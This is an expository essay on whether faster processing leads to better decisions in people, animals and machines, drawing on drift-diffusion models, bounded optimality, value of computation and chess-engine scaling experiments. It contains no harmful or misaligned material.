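# Does a Faster Mind Decide Better? Speed and Quality of Judgement in People, Animals and Machines

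## What does it mean for a mind to be faster and a decision to be better?

Brains and computers differ in how quickly they carry out the steps that lead to a decision. Psychologists have timed those steps since the nineteenth century, and biologists and computer scientists later took up the same subject. All of this work bears on whether a system that processes information faster also decides better. The question has recently become a practical one too, because AI companies now sell the same model at more than one speed.

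A *speed-up* is the same mental or computational process running k times faster, with nothing else changed. A chess player with a tenfold speed-up does ten minutes of thinking in one minute, but knows the same openings and has the same blind spots.

### Thinking faster and deciding sooner

Suppose Anna and Ben each want a used car. Anna reads an inspection report in five minutes, and Ben takes fifteen. Ben reads one report, likes the car, and buys it after fifteen minutes. Anna reads eight reports and buys a car after forty minutes. She thinks three times as fast as Ben, yet her *decision time*, the time from facing a choice to making it, is well over twice as long as his. Her decision time depends both on how fast she reads, which is a property of her mind, and on when she chooses to stop.

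Psychologists build this separation into their models. In the drift-diffusion model, for instance, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution* points out that a person's preference for speed over accuracy (the height of the threshold) is mathematically independent of their ability to extract information (the rate at which evidence builds up).

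Computer scientists make a similar distinction. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian study programs that must act in a world that changes while they compute. To find out what extra speed is worth, they run the program on a machine "speeded up by a factor k". They explain in a footnote that they don't just let the program run k times longer because their programs control their own running time and trade it off against the quality of the answer. They add that slowing the whole environment by a factor of k would be equivalent but less realistic.

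Their three example rules show that a faster machine can be right to decide later. On the ordinary machine, the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If each second reduces an answer's value by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single rule with the highest net value, q − ct, where q is the answer's quality and t is the time taken. When c is 0.12 and the agent must answer, every rule has a negative net value on the ordinary machine, and the 2-second rule comes closest to zero (0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04). On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule takes 3.5 seconds and has the highest net value (0.7 − 0.42 = 0.28). So the faster machine should answer after 3.5 seconds and the slower one after 2.

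Some AI products have a separate control for each of the two. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes a setting that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster for a higher price. The page contrasts this with a lower "effort level", which means less thinking time and possibly worse results on complex tasks. Fast mode comes close to a pure speed-up, while lowering the effort is mostly a way of deciding sooner. I say "mostly" advisedly

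According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the effort level controls how many files the model reads and how much it verifies, as well as how much it thinks. The claim that fast mode leaves quality unchanged comes from the vendor.

### Three ways to spend a speed-up

An agent that becomes faster can give the same answer earlier, think more before the same deadline, or make more decisions in the same time.

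Giving the same answer sooner doesn't make the choice itself any better or worse. It helps only where delay does harm, and the relevant measure is then *latency*, the whole delay between a situation arising and the answer taking effect. Thinking is often a small part of that delay. If an ambulance dispatcher thinks for one minute and the ambulance then drives for nine, thinking ten times faster cuts the total only from ten minutes to 9.1. The drive is a *bottleneck*, a step that doesn't get faster when thinking does. Computers have such delays too. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Fast mode* says the speed gain is in how quickly the model produces text, not in the wait before the first text appears.

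Of the three, only thinking more before the same deadline can improve the choice itself, and only if a shortage of time was causing the errors. With Russell and Subramanian's rules and a deadline of 5 seconds, the ordinary machine has time only for the answer worth 0.5, while one twice as fast has time for the answer worth 0.7. If the deadline is 7 seconds, the ordinary machine already reaches 0.7, and doubling its speed adds nothing because no better rule exists.

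An uncertain deadline makes speed more useful. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that runs all three rules in order and must act on its best answer so far at a moment it can't predict. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the agent earns 0.25 on average. If we double the agent's speed in their formula and leave its program unchanged, the average rises to about 0.44.

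Making more decisions in the same time doesn't improve any one of them, but it can raise the total payoff, and it gives an agent that learns from its results more practice. An agent can also split a speed-up between several uses. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They compared an all-purpose program running on a machine four times as fast with programs tailored to each pattern of arrivals running on the ordinary machine. The all-purpose program sorted more letters, and did so more accurately, across the whole range of arrival rates.

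### More copies, and more evidence

One person thinking ten times faster can finish some tasks sooner than ten people thinking at normal speed. Extra people help with work that splits into independent parts, as when ten chess players each study a different opening move. But no player can work out the answer to a reply before knowing the reply. A higher *serial speed*, the rate at which one step follows another, also saves time when each step needs the result of the last.

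*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about forms of superintelligence, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The notes suggest that a fast single system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. One objection is that people in a group know different things. The notes point out that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times, but speed alone doesn't supply those approaches. Someone who knows no chemistry would still have to spend some of the extra time learning it.

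The internet example also overstates the fast searcher's advantage, because web pages load no faster for her than for anyone else. A faster mind doesn't make evidence arrive sooner. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes a 1958 experiment by Becker in which people looked at lettered cards, one after another, until they could tell which of several known mixtures the cards came from. If a new card appeared every second, an ordinary viewer and a mind running a thousand times faster would both have seen five cards after five seconds. The faster mind could use all the information in those five, which would help if the ordinary viewer was overlooking some of it, but it couldn't see the sixth any sooner.

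### What makes a decision better

*Decision quality* is how good the chosen option is by a stated standard, and changing the standard can change which decision-maker ranks higher. The simplest standard is the share of choices that are correct. Another is *regret*, the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen, so large mistakes count more than small ones. A third is the expected value of the choice minus the value lost through delay.

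Two hypothetical purchasing clerks, Clara and Dev, each make the same ten choices between suppliers. Clara spends one minute on each choice and gets nine right, but her one mistake costs £50. Dev spends six minutes on each and gets six right, but his four mistakes cost £1 each. Each minute of delay costs the firm £1.

| Average per decision | Clara | Dev | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 90% | 60% | Clara |
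| Regret | £5.00 | £0.40 | Dev |
| Regret plus cost of delay | £6.00 | £6.40 | Clara |

The best available options are the same for both clerks, so the clerk with the lower figure in the last row also achieves the higher value net of delay. If Dev worked twice as fast but made the same choices, he would take three minutes per decision, his total loss would fall to £3.40, and he would beat Clara on the last measure too. Someone who counted only correct answers would see no improvement.

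Much laboratory work judges decisions by counting correct answers. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, object that the reward for most decisions in nature depends on the value of the option chosen, not on whether the choice was correct. An animal choosing between two pieces of food gets the value of the piece it takes, even if the other was slightly better. If the two are equally good, there is no correct answer, and the animal does best to take either one as quickly as possible. They make an exception for life-or-death choices, such as judging whether a shape in the grass is a predator, where they think the trade-off between speed and accuracy is the right thing to study.

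### The speed-accuracy trade-off

The speed-accuracy trade-off is the tendency of the same agent to make more errors when it decides sooner. Heitz traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. Researchers have since found the trade-off in house-hunting ants, bumblebees, monkeys and people. The usual explanation is that an agent stops when the evidence reaches a threshold. If the threshold is low, the agent stops early and a run of misleading evidence can lead it to the wrong answer, whereas a higher threshold gives the noise time to average out. This trade-off applies when the agent decides sooner with the same processor. If the processor becomes twice as fast, then where computation is the limit, the agent can reach in two seconds the accuracy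 that used to take four.

### Why quick choices can look like good ones

Comparing many quick and slow decisions doesn't show how speed affects their quality, because the decisions differ in other ways besides speed.

Difficulty is the most obvious thing that affects both how long a decision takes and how good it is. Suppose a chess player takes two seconds on easy positions and gets 98% right, and ten seconds on hard ones and gets 70% right. Her quick moves are much better than her slow ones, but making her play the hard positions in two seconds would presumably make her worse. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined 24.6 million moves from amateur online games and 880,000 from top tournaments. It used only positions with six or fewer pieces on the board, where computers have worked out perfect play and blunders can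 be identified with certainty. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders significantly better than the player's skill or the time available. Players also choose how long to take over each move, so a comparison of fast and slow moves that ignores difficulty may largely be a comparison of easy and hard positions.

Skill similarly makes it hard to tell whether speed improves decisions. An expert may answer both quickly and well because she knows more, and speeding up a novice's thinking would not give him that knowledge.

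Speed and accuracy also depend on the stopping rule. Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, warn that neither can serve directly as an index of ability, because people differ in how they trade one for the other. For example, older people respond more slowly on simple tasks, and Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, list several possible reasons: slower processing, poorer eyesight, slower movements or more caution. Von Krause, Radev and Voß (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, used a diffusion model to separate such components in data from over a million people. They concluded that mental speed holds up until about 60, even though response speeds start to fall much earlier.

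Sticking to one person and one task doesn't fully solve the problem either. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines and set accuracy to rise from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadlines got longer. Within any single deadline, though, slower answers could be more accurate than faster ones, less accurate, or no different, depending only on how fast errors were compared with correct answers.

A better method is to set deadlines and measure how accuracy grows with time. Heitz and Engle did this in 2007 with people of high and low working memory capacity, who had to name the middle letter of strings like HHSHH under deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds. On these conflicting strings, both groups were near chance when they answered very fast, and both seemed to reach the same accuracy given enough time, but the high-capacity group reached it sooner. This looks a lot like a difference in processing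 speed, and an average taken at one deadline could easily have missed it. However, the comparison is still between different people, who may differ in more than speed.

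## How much does speed help when evidence is noisy?

No experimenter can double the speed of a person's mind without changing anything else about it, but making that change in a mathematical model takes one line of algebra. The drift-diffusion model suits this purpose because it predicts both how often an agent errs and how long it takes to decide.

### From batch inspection to the drift-diffusion model

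The model comes from a wartime method of inspecting goods. Suppose an inspector knows that good batches contain 5% defective items and bad ones 20%, and that the two are equally common. She tests one item at a time. A defective item is four times as likely to come from a bad batch, so it multiplies the odds that the batch is bad by four. A sound item multiplies the odds that the batch is good by only about 1.19. She stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. If the first three items are all defective, the odds are 64 to 1 and she rejects the batch, but if every item is sound, she has to test 18 to accept it.

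The statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed this rule independently during the Second World War (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*). Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The rule saves observations by stopping early when the evidence strongly favours one option and continuing longer when the evidence is unclear.

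Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the inspector's running total rises and falls until it reaches an upper or lower limit. If the observations become very small and very frequent, the running total becomes a drift-diffusion process. Psychologists adopted the idea around 1960. Ratcliff's 1978 version also let the strength of the evidence vary between trials, which greatly affects what speed can achieve.

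In a typical experiment, a viewer watches a cloud of dots. Most of them move at random, and she has to say whether the rest are moving left or right. In the model, her total starts at zero. In each short interval dt it moves towards the correct answer by v·dt on average, where v is the *drift*, and it also gets a random jolt with variance s²·dt, where s is the *noise*. If the total reaches +z she gives the correct answer, and if it reaches −z she gives the wrong one. Two formulas follow:

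error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vz/s²))

mean decision time = (z/v) · tanh(vz/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If v, s and z all equal 1 and time is in seconds, the viewer gets 11.9% of trials wrong and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide, not counting the time her eyes and hands need.

If the experimenter instead requires her to answer at exactly 0.76 seconds on every trial, her error rate is 19.1%. She has the same amount of time on average, but she can no longer use less of it on clear trials and more on unclear ones.

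### Doubling the speed

If the whole process runs twice as fast, each second contains twice as many steps and twice as many random jolts. The drift per second and the variance of the noise both double, so the ratio v/s² stays the same. With the same threshold, the viewer is wrong just as often but decides in half the time.

She can also keep her average time at 0.76 seconds and require more evidence before she answers. Her threshold then rises from 1 to about 1.64, and her errors fall to 3.6%. At four times the speed, she can raise the threshold to about 3.06, and her errors fall to 0.2%.

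| Speed | Same threshold: errors | Same threshold: mean time | Same mean time: errors | Answer at exactly 0.76 s: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 11.9% | 0.76 s | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 2× | 11.9% | 0.38 s | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| 4× | 11.9% | 0.19 s | 0.2% | 4.0% |

The errors in the fourth column fall steeply because the odds of being right grow exponentially with the threshold. Those odds are 7.4 to 1 at normal speed, 27 to 1 at double speed and about 455 to 1 at four times normal speed. With a fixed deadline, the gain is smaller but still large.

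Getting more out of the evidence is different from processing it faster. If the drift doubles and the noise stays the same, the viewer's errors fall to 1.8% and her mean time falls to 0.48 seconds, without her changing her threshold. An ordinary viewer would have to process evidence four times as fast to match her. Averaging reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so speed is a fairly inefficient way to get a clearer signal.

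### When the evidence sets the limit

These gains depend on the assumption that a faster mind collects more evidence per second. That may be about right for someone searching her memory, but it's wrong if all the uncertainty lies in the dots on the screen, because a faster viewer has to wait as long as anyone else for the next frame, just as she would for the next of Becker's cards. If the ordinary viewer was already making full use of the frames, the faster one saves time only in sensing and responding.

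Real cases probably lie in between, since nerves add noise of their own. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the screen and half from the viewer's nervous system. A faster viewer could read each frame many times and average out her own noise, provided the errors in her readings are independent. Even infinite speed would remove only her half of the noise. At the same mean decision time, that would cut her errors from 11.9% to 3.6%, the same drop that doubling her speed achieved when all the noise was internal.

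The gain also runs out if some of the evidence is misleading. If a seller has wound back a car's mileage, the car looks better the more closely a buyer studies the dashboard. Ratcliff's model captures this by letting the drift vary from case to case. If the drift has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it points the wrong way in 2.3% of cases, and in those cases more thinking makes the agent surer of the wrong answer. Bogacz and colleagues show that no threshold or amount of time can bring the error rate below that share, so accuracy cannot exceed 97.7%.

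With this mix of cases and a deadline of 0.76 seconds, an agent at normal speed errs in 21% of cases. The error rate falls to 5.3% at ten times that speed, 2.6% at a hundred times and 2.3% at a thousand times, so most of the improvement comes from the first tenfold speed-up. If the drift were the same in every case, that first speed-up alone would cut the error rate to 0.3%.

An agent's own forgetting can also limit its accuracy. Bogacz and colleagues analyse agents that forget, or "leak", earlier evidence as new evidence comes in. With the drift and noise of one participant in an earlier experiment (2.19 and 1) and a leak rate of 3 per second, the error rate at a fixed deadline is at least 3.7%, however late the deadline is. Speeding up the whole agent doesn't lower this minimum, because the agent also forgets faster.

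People do seem to face limits like these. Bogacz and colleagues note that people rarely reach perfect accuracy, even when they have unlimited time and accuracy is the priority.

### How to spend a speed-up

Whether the viewer should use her extra speed to finish sooner or to make fewer errors depends on her goal. One common goal is to maximize the *reward rate*, the number of correct answers per unit of time. It equals the share of correct answers divided by the average time from one choice to the next, including any waiting.

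The best threshold depends heavily on how long she has to wait between trials. If the next trial starts the instant she answers, she should guess at once, since half of an enormous number of guesses will be right. If she has to wait a long time for each trial, she should set a high threshold to avoid wasting one. The best threshold is also highest for tasks of middling difficulty, because she should guess immediately when there is no usable evidence and can answer almost immediately when the evidence is overwhelming.

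For a viewer with v = s = 1 who runs at k times normal speed and waits D seconds between trials, the threshold z that maximizes the reward rate satisfies exp(2z) + 2z = 1 + 2kD. The table gives the results for a long and a short wait.

| Wait between trials | Speed | Errors at best threshold | Mean decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1× | 10.2% | 0.87 s | 9.2 |
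| 5 s | 2× | 5.2% | 0.65 s | 10.1 |
| 5 s | 4× | 2.6% | 0.43 s | 10.8 |
| 1 s | 1× | 31.2% | 0.15 s | 35.9 |
| 1 s | 2× | 21.3% | 0.19 s | 39.8 |
| 1 s | 4× | 12.4% | 0.18 s | 44.4 |

With the five-second wait, a faster decision-maker does best by using the extra speed partly to decide sooner and partly to decide more accurately. Evidence takes less time to collect, so it is worth collecting more, but each additional bit removes fewer errors than the last. Once the best threshold is high, it rises only with the logarithm of speed, so decision time must fall at very high speeds.

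With the one-second wait, the viewer who doubles her speed should take slightly *longer* over each choice. At normal speed, good evidence takes so long to gather that she does better to guess hastily and move on, but at double speed gathering it is worth the time.

It makes little difference here how a viewer divides the extra speed between answering sooner and answering more accurately. With the five-second wait and double speed, she gets 9.9 correct answers per minute if she uses all the extra speed to answer sooner, 10.0 if she uses it all for accuracy, and 10.1 with the best mixture. The wait matters more, because no speed-up can take her past 12 per minute.

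People can get close to the best threshold. In *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, Simen, Contreras and colleagues (2009) found that people's behaviour came close to the theory's predictions even when the best threshold changed between blocks of trials. But Bogacz and colleagues describe work by Maddox and Bohil in which people gave up some reward to be right more often, even though the experimenters had told them to maximise reward. That can be sensible if errors carry a penalty of their own, in which case more of any speed-up should be used to improve accuracy. In a later review, Holmes and Cohen caution that the model yields the best trade-off only for a restricted class of two-choice tasks.

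Researchers only partly understand how brains shift the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, neurons in an area that helps control the eyes appear to add up noisy signals from a motion-sensitive area, and the moment their firing reaches a fixed threshold predicts the response. The simplest way to answer sooner is to shorten the distance between the starting level and the threshold. Some models place the stopping rule in the cortex and others in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Rapid decision threshold modulation by reward rate in a neural network* (Simen, Cohen and Holmes, 2006) describes a network that uses the reward rate to adjust its own threshold. Several researchers now think that hurrying also has other effects, such as making the brain respond more strongly to incoming evidence.

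### Why an agent's slow choices can be its worst

If the threshold stays fixed and every case has the same drift, quick and slow answers are equally reliable. When the total reaches the threshold, the odds that the answer is right are exp(2vz/s²). In the first example, the odds are 7.4 to 1 whether the viewer took a fifth of a second or three seconds.

Many experiments find that slower choices are more often wrong. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show that a perfectly rational agent would produce this pattern if it didn't know in advance how much its options differed in value.

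Wald's inspector knows that her batch has either 5% or 20% defects, so if her evidence is still balanced after a long inspection, she has just been unlucky and should carry on. But if a diner choosing between two unfamiliar dishes still can't tell after a long time which she would prefer, they are probably about equally good, and finding out which is slightly better would waste time. She should therefore settle for less and less evidence as time passes. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that her threshold, the amount of evidence she should require before choosing, eventually falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time she has spent deciding.

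A lower threshold makes the agent's answer less reliable. With v = s = 1, the agent is right 88% of the time if the threshold is 1 when it stops, 73% if the threshold has dropped to 0.5, and 62% if it has dropped to 0.25.

More time still brings more evidence, which by itself makes later answers better. Two selection effects work against this. On any given problem, the agent stops early when the evidence happens to be strong, and strong evidence is usually right. It also stops early on easy problems, where one option is much better than the other. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, averaged over many decisions, these effects together always outweigh the benefit of extra evidence, provided the agent has correct expectations about the problems it faces. They don't claim that accuracy must fall steadily when the agent faces the same problem repeatedly. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*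 (2019) generalises the result to an agent that also chooses how to divide its attention between the options. The prediction also fits data from professional chess, where Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter found in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) that faster moves were better.

The theory describes choices whose timing the agent picks, so it doesn't imply that the diner would choose better if she hurried. If somebody else interrupts her at a random moment, she does better the later the interruption comes. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the working version of the same paper, cites reports by Swensson and by Luce that slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed, which fits this distinction.

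The relation between speed and accuracy can also reverse when we compare two agents instead of one agent's choices. An agent that loses little by waiting will tend to deliberate longer than an impatient one and be right more often, even though each agent's slow choices are its least accurate.

Fudenberg and colleagues give an approximate formula in which the height of the threshold is inversely proportional to the loss from time spent gathering evidence. Thinking twice as fast halves that loss for each piece of evidence, so at any given point in her deliberation the diner should require about twice as strong a balance of evidence before she stops.

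### Fixed or falling thresholds?

Researchers disagree about whether people lower their thresholds as they deliberate. The case that they do starts from two failures of the simplest model, which has a fixed threshold and no variation in drift. This model predicts response times that are too long when the evidence is weak or the options are close in value, and it cannot produce errors that are slower than correct answers.

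A model with a fixed threshold can explain slow errors if drift varies between trials, as Ratcliff proposed. Most errors happen on trials with a low drift, and those trials also take longer. So the lower accuracy of slow answers doesn't show that the threshold has fallen. Fudenberg and colleagues' own theorems imply that if difficulty varies in the way they assume, accuracy falls with time even when the threshold stays fixed. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) also cautions that response time alone may be an unreliable guide to how complex a problem is.

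Fudenberg and colleagues object that the variable-drift model with a fixed threshold has no foundation in optimal learning. In their own test, a falling threshold close to the optimal one described more participants than either a fixed threshold or one that falls exponentially. This is some evidence for their view, but they say their data were too limited to formally compare the exact optimal model with the exponential one. They also prove that almost any shape of threshold is optimal if the penalty for taking longer can change freely during the decision. A falling threshold in someone's choices therefore wouldn't show that she was deciding optimally without separate evidence of what that penalty was for her.

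Where a speed-up saves time depends on whether the agent's threshold is fixed or falling. With s = z = 1, an agent with a fixed threshold spends about a second on a near-tie and a quarter of a second on a clear case with a drift of 4. If it doubles its speed and keeps the same threshold, most of the time saved comes from near-ties, where little is at stake. An agent with a falling threshold already cuts those choices short, so a speed-up saves it less time on them.

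## How much does speed help when answers must be searched for?

A chess player has all the facts in front of her, and a computer with enough time could work out the best move with certainty. Planning a delivery route with known distances is similar, and so is choosing which projects to fund when their costs and returns are known. These decisions don't require waiting for evidence, so speed ought to help more than it did with the dots on the screen. But some searches grow so quickly with the size of the problem that even an enormous speed-up makes little difference.

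### How the work grows

The benefit of a speed-up depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. One standard method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n towns takes about n³ steps. Ten times as many towns require a thousand times as many steps, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many towns in the same time.

Suppose a firm has n possible projects and checks every combination to find the best return within its budget. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional project doubles the number to check. Ten doublings multiply the number by about a thousand, so a firm that searches a thousand times faster can consider only about ten more projects in the same time.

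In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves, and her opponent has about 35 replies to each. Looking one move further ahead (counting each side's move separately) multiplies the work by 35, so a thousandfold speed-up adds just under two moves of depth. A program can search deeper by skipping lines that can't change its choice. If it has already found a safe move, and the first reply it examines to another move would cost it its queen, it can skip the other replies to that move. If the program always examines the best moves first, this shortcut cuts the effective number of options at each step from 35 to about six, the square root of 35. The same speed-up then adds about four moves of depth.

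| How the work grows | Size manageable in a million steps | Size manageable in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 100 towns | 1,000 towns |
| 2ⁿ | 20 projects | 30 projects |
| 35 branches per move | 3.9 moves deep | 5.8 moves deep |
| 35 branches, ideal pruning | 7.8 moves deep | 11.7 moves deep |

A machine that can solve larger problems doesn't always make better decisions. If the firm has only 15 projects, both machines find the best combination, and the fast one just finds it sooner. With 200 projects, neither can check more than a tiny fraction of the combinations, so the decision depends on the quality of the shortcuts they use, such as funding the projects with the highest return per pound first.

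### When more computing is worth its cost

An agent that can't search everything needs to know when to stop. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the loss from the time it takes. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed using this idea to control chess search, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Under the stopping rule in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent acts on the best option found so far as soon as no further computation has a positive value.

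In an example adapted from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), an agent has three options. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and C is worth 0. The agent can calculate the exact value of A or of B, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from the value it gets.

Without calculating, the agent should pick B, which is worth 1 on average. If it first calculates A's value, then half the time it finds that A is worth 1.5 and switches to A, and otherwise it stays with B. This raises its average payoff to 1.25, or 1.05 after the 0.2 deducted for calculating, a net gain of 0.05.

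Calculating B alone has no value because the result can't change the choice. Even if B turned out to be worth only 0.25, the agent would still prefer it to the average of A. But if the agent goes on to calculate A whenever B turns out low, the two steps together have a small positive value (0.0125). An agent that looks only one computation ahead would miss this. Hay and colleagues note that such agents tend to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change their choice.

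On a machine half as fast, each calculation would subtract 0.4 from the agent's payoff, and the agent should take B at once. On a machine twice as fast, each would subtract 0.1, and the value of starting with A would rise from 0.05 to about 0.16. Part of that rise comes from calculating B when A turns out well, which is worthwhile at this speed.

An agent that knew both values from the start would score 1.31 on average, so no machine can improve on its first guess by more than 0.31 on average. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average total penalty for computing never exceeds this *value of perfect information*. Because the limit applies to the total penalty, a faster agent can fit more computations under it, but the limit still restricts how long the agent can think on average.

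In one case, an agent chooses between an option worth half a prize and an option with an unknown chance of winning the whole prize. It can simulate the second option before choosing. If each simulation costs 1% of the prize, the agent should never run more than 22. An agent ten times faster should never run more than 247, which would take only slightly longer than the slower agent's 22.

The stopping rule is hard to follow. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding which computations are worthwhile also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Real programs therefore use approximations.

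### Why one sample can be enough

For some decisions, further thinking very soon adds almost no value. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, describe a driver who must choose between a bridge and a tunnel on her way to the airport. She can't calculate the traffic, but she can imagine a plausible traffic pattern and see which route would be faster. Each imagined pattern is a sample from her beliefs. After a few samples, she takes the route that was faster most often.

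Suppose all her beliefs together favour one route, and the chance that this route is better is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. If she could weigh all her beliefs at once, she would always take the favoured route and be right 75% of the time on average. With one sample she is right 66.7% of the time, with three 70%, and with five 71.4%. With an odd number k of samples, she falls short of 75% by 1/(4(k + 2)).

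A thousandfold speed-up would let her draw about a thousand samples in the time of one and come within 0.03 percentage points of the ceiling. It could never take her past the ceiling, because her remaining errors come from not knowing where the traffic is, which she can't learn by imagining more samples.

Her time matters as well. Suppose carrying out a choice takes ten times as long as drawing a sample, and she earns £1 for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. In their model, she earns the most per hour by taking one sample per choice. If she thinks ten times faster but acts no faster, she should take five samples, and her hourly earnings rise by 12%. Another tenfold speed-up raises the best number of samples to 17 and her earnings by a further 6.5%. After that, even infinite speed would add less than 4%. If she loses £1 for each wrong choice, she should take slightly more samples,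 three at normal speed and nine at ten times that speed.

Vul and colleagues also tried rules that stop early when the first samples agree. The best versions used about as many samples as the fixed rule and earned about as much.

People may make judgements by sampling only one or two possible answers and then stopping. When researchers asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do. We would expect both results if each person sampled this way.

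The result depends on having just two options and samples that reflect the driver's beliefs accurately. It doesn't carry over to chess, where overlooking a single reply can lose the game and a player can't find that reply by sampling typical ones.

### A faster machine or a better program

Russell and Subramanian propose judging programs by *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. They reject the standard of eventually finding the right answer, because a chess program could meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over each move.

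Few programs of any complexity could meet that standard, so they also define a weaker one, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, for some fixed number k, the program would do at least as well in the worst case on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the ordinary machine. The same k must work for every problem above some level of complexity. They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines" because it just needs a faster machine.

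The definition separates flaws that speed can fix from flaws it can't. Suppose one program checks all 2ⁿ combinations of n items, and another solves the same problem in n³ steps. With 20 items, the first program needs a machine about 130 times faster to keep up. With 30 items it needs one 40,000 times faster, and with 50 items one nine billion times faster. Any given speed-up therefore lets the first program keep up only until the problem gets slightly larger.

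However, a fixed speed-up can make up for some kinds of ignorance. The all-purpose mail sorter's fourfold speed advantage makes up for not having a known deadline. Without one, an all-purpose program runs a one-second method, then a two-second method, then a four-second one, and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. The worst time for a deadline is just before a run ends. If it comes just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed, but the best finished answer is from the four-second run. At worst, the program wastes almost three-quarters of its time, so quadrupling its speed makes up the loss.

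The definition is weak because it sets no limit on k, the number of times faster a program's machine may need to be. A program that needed a machine a billion times faster would still qualify, although Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with qualifying programs only if k weren't enormous. In practice, then, someone has to measure k. Chess programmers do something close to this when they give an old engine extra time until it plays about as well as a new one.

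### What doubling the speed does for a chess engine

Chess engines are unusually well suited to this question because an experimenter can change an engine's thinking time and leave everything else alone, and game results show whether its moves improved. On the Elo scale used for ratings, a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player with a 14-point lead about 52%.

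*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an experiment with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading free chess engine. Its published rating was 3302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Starting from that rating, the experimenter played the engine against a copy of itself with half the time, repeated this twelve times, and added up the rating losses. Averaging over four halvings at a time reduces the noise.

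| Positions per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 points |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 points |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 points |

The doubling at the bottom of the range added 335 points, and the one at the top added 14. The figures for individual doublings are unreliable, since some are based on only 100 games, and the gains don't fall smoothly. One doubling in the middle added 53 points, while the one just below it added 175. But the overall decline is far too large to be explained by noise.

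The size of the decline depends on the engine. A similar experiment with Houdini 3 found a smoother fall, from 303 points for the doubling that started at 2,000 positions per move to 79 for the one that started at 2 million. Stockfish 8 gained about 28 points from a doubling in that last range. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a contributor found that the weaker engine Gaviota levelled off at about 125 points per doubling where Komodo gained 81. Another TalkChess thread, *Elo points gain from doubling time*, gives a formula for Komodo in which each doubling adds about 10% less than the one before.

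This growth is slower than the search tree alone would suggest. If every extra move of depth improved play equally, each doubling of speed would add the same number of rating points. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson made versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different depths. The gains were roughly constant at first, at about 100 points per doubling, but shrank once the machine's rating passed about 2000.

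Giving a chess engine more thinking time is nearly the same as making it faster, but Stockfish's developers have also tested speed directly. They switched off a shortcut that saves the program from repeating arithmetic, which cut its speed by 46%. The slower version lost about 68 rating points, give or take ten, in games with a minute per side plus a little extra time for each move.

An older test compared one fast processor with several ordinary ones. Eight processors working together gained 179 rating points over one processor with the same time limit, while a single processor given eight times as long gained 218. Parallel search therefore produced about four-fifths of the rating gain from serial speed.

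A faster engine also needs more memory, because it stores the positions it has examined to avoid searching them again. Cutting this memory to one megabyte lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games and 95 in four-minute games. An engine that became four times faster without more memory would presumably have the same problem.

### How draws hide some of the gain

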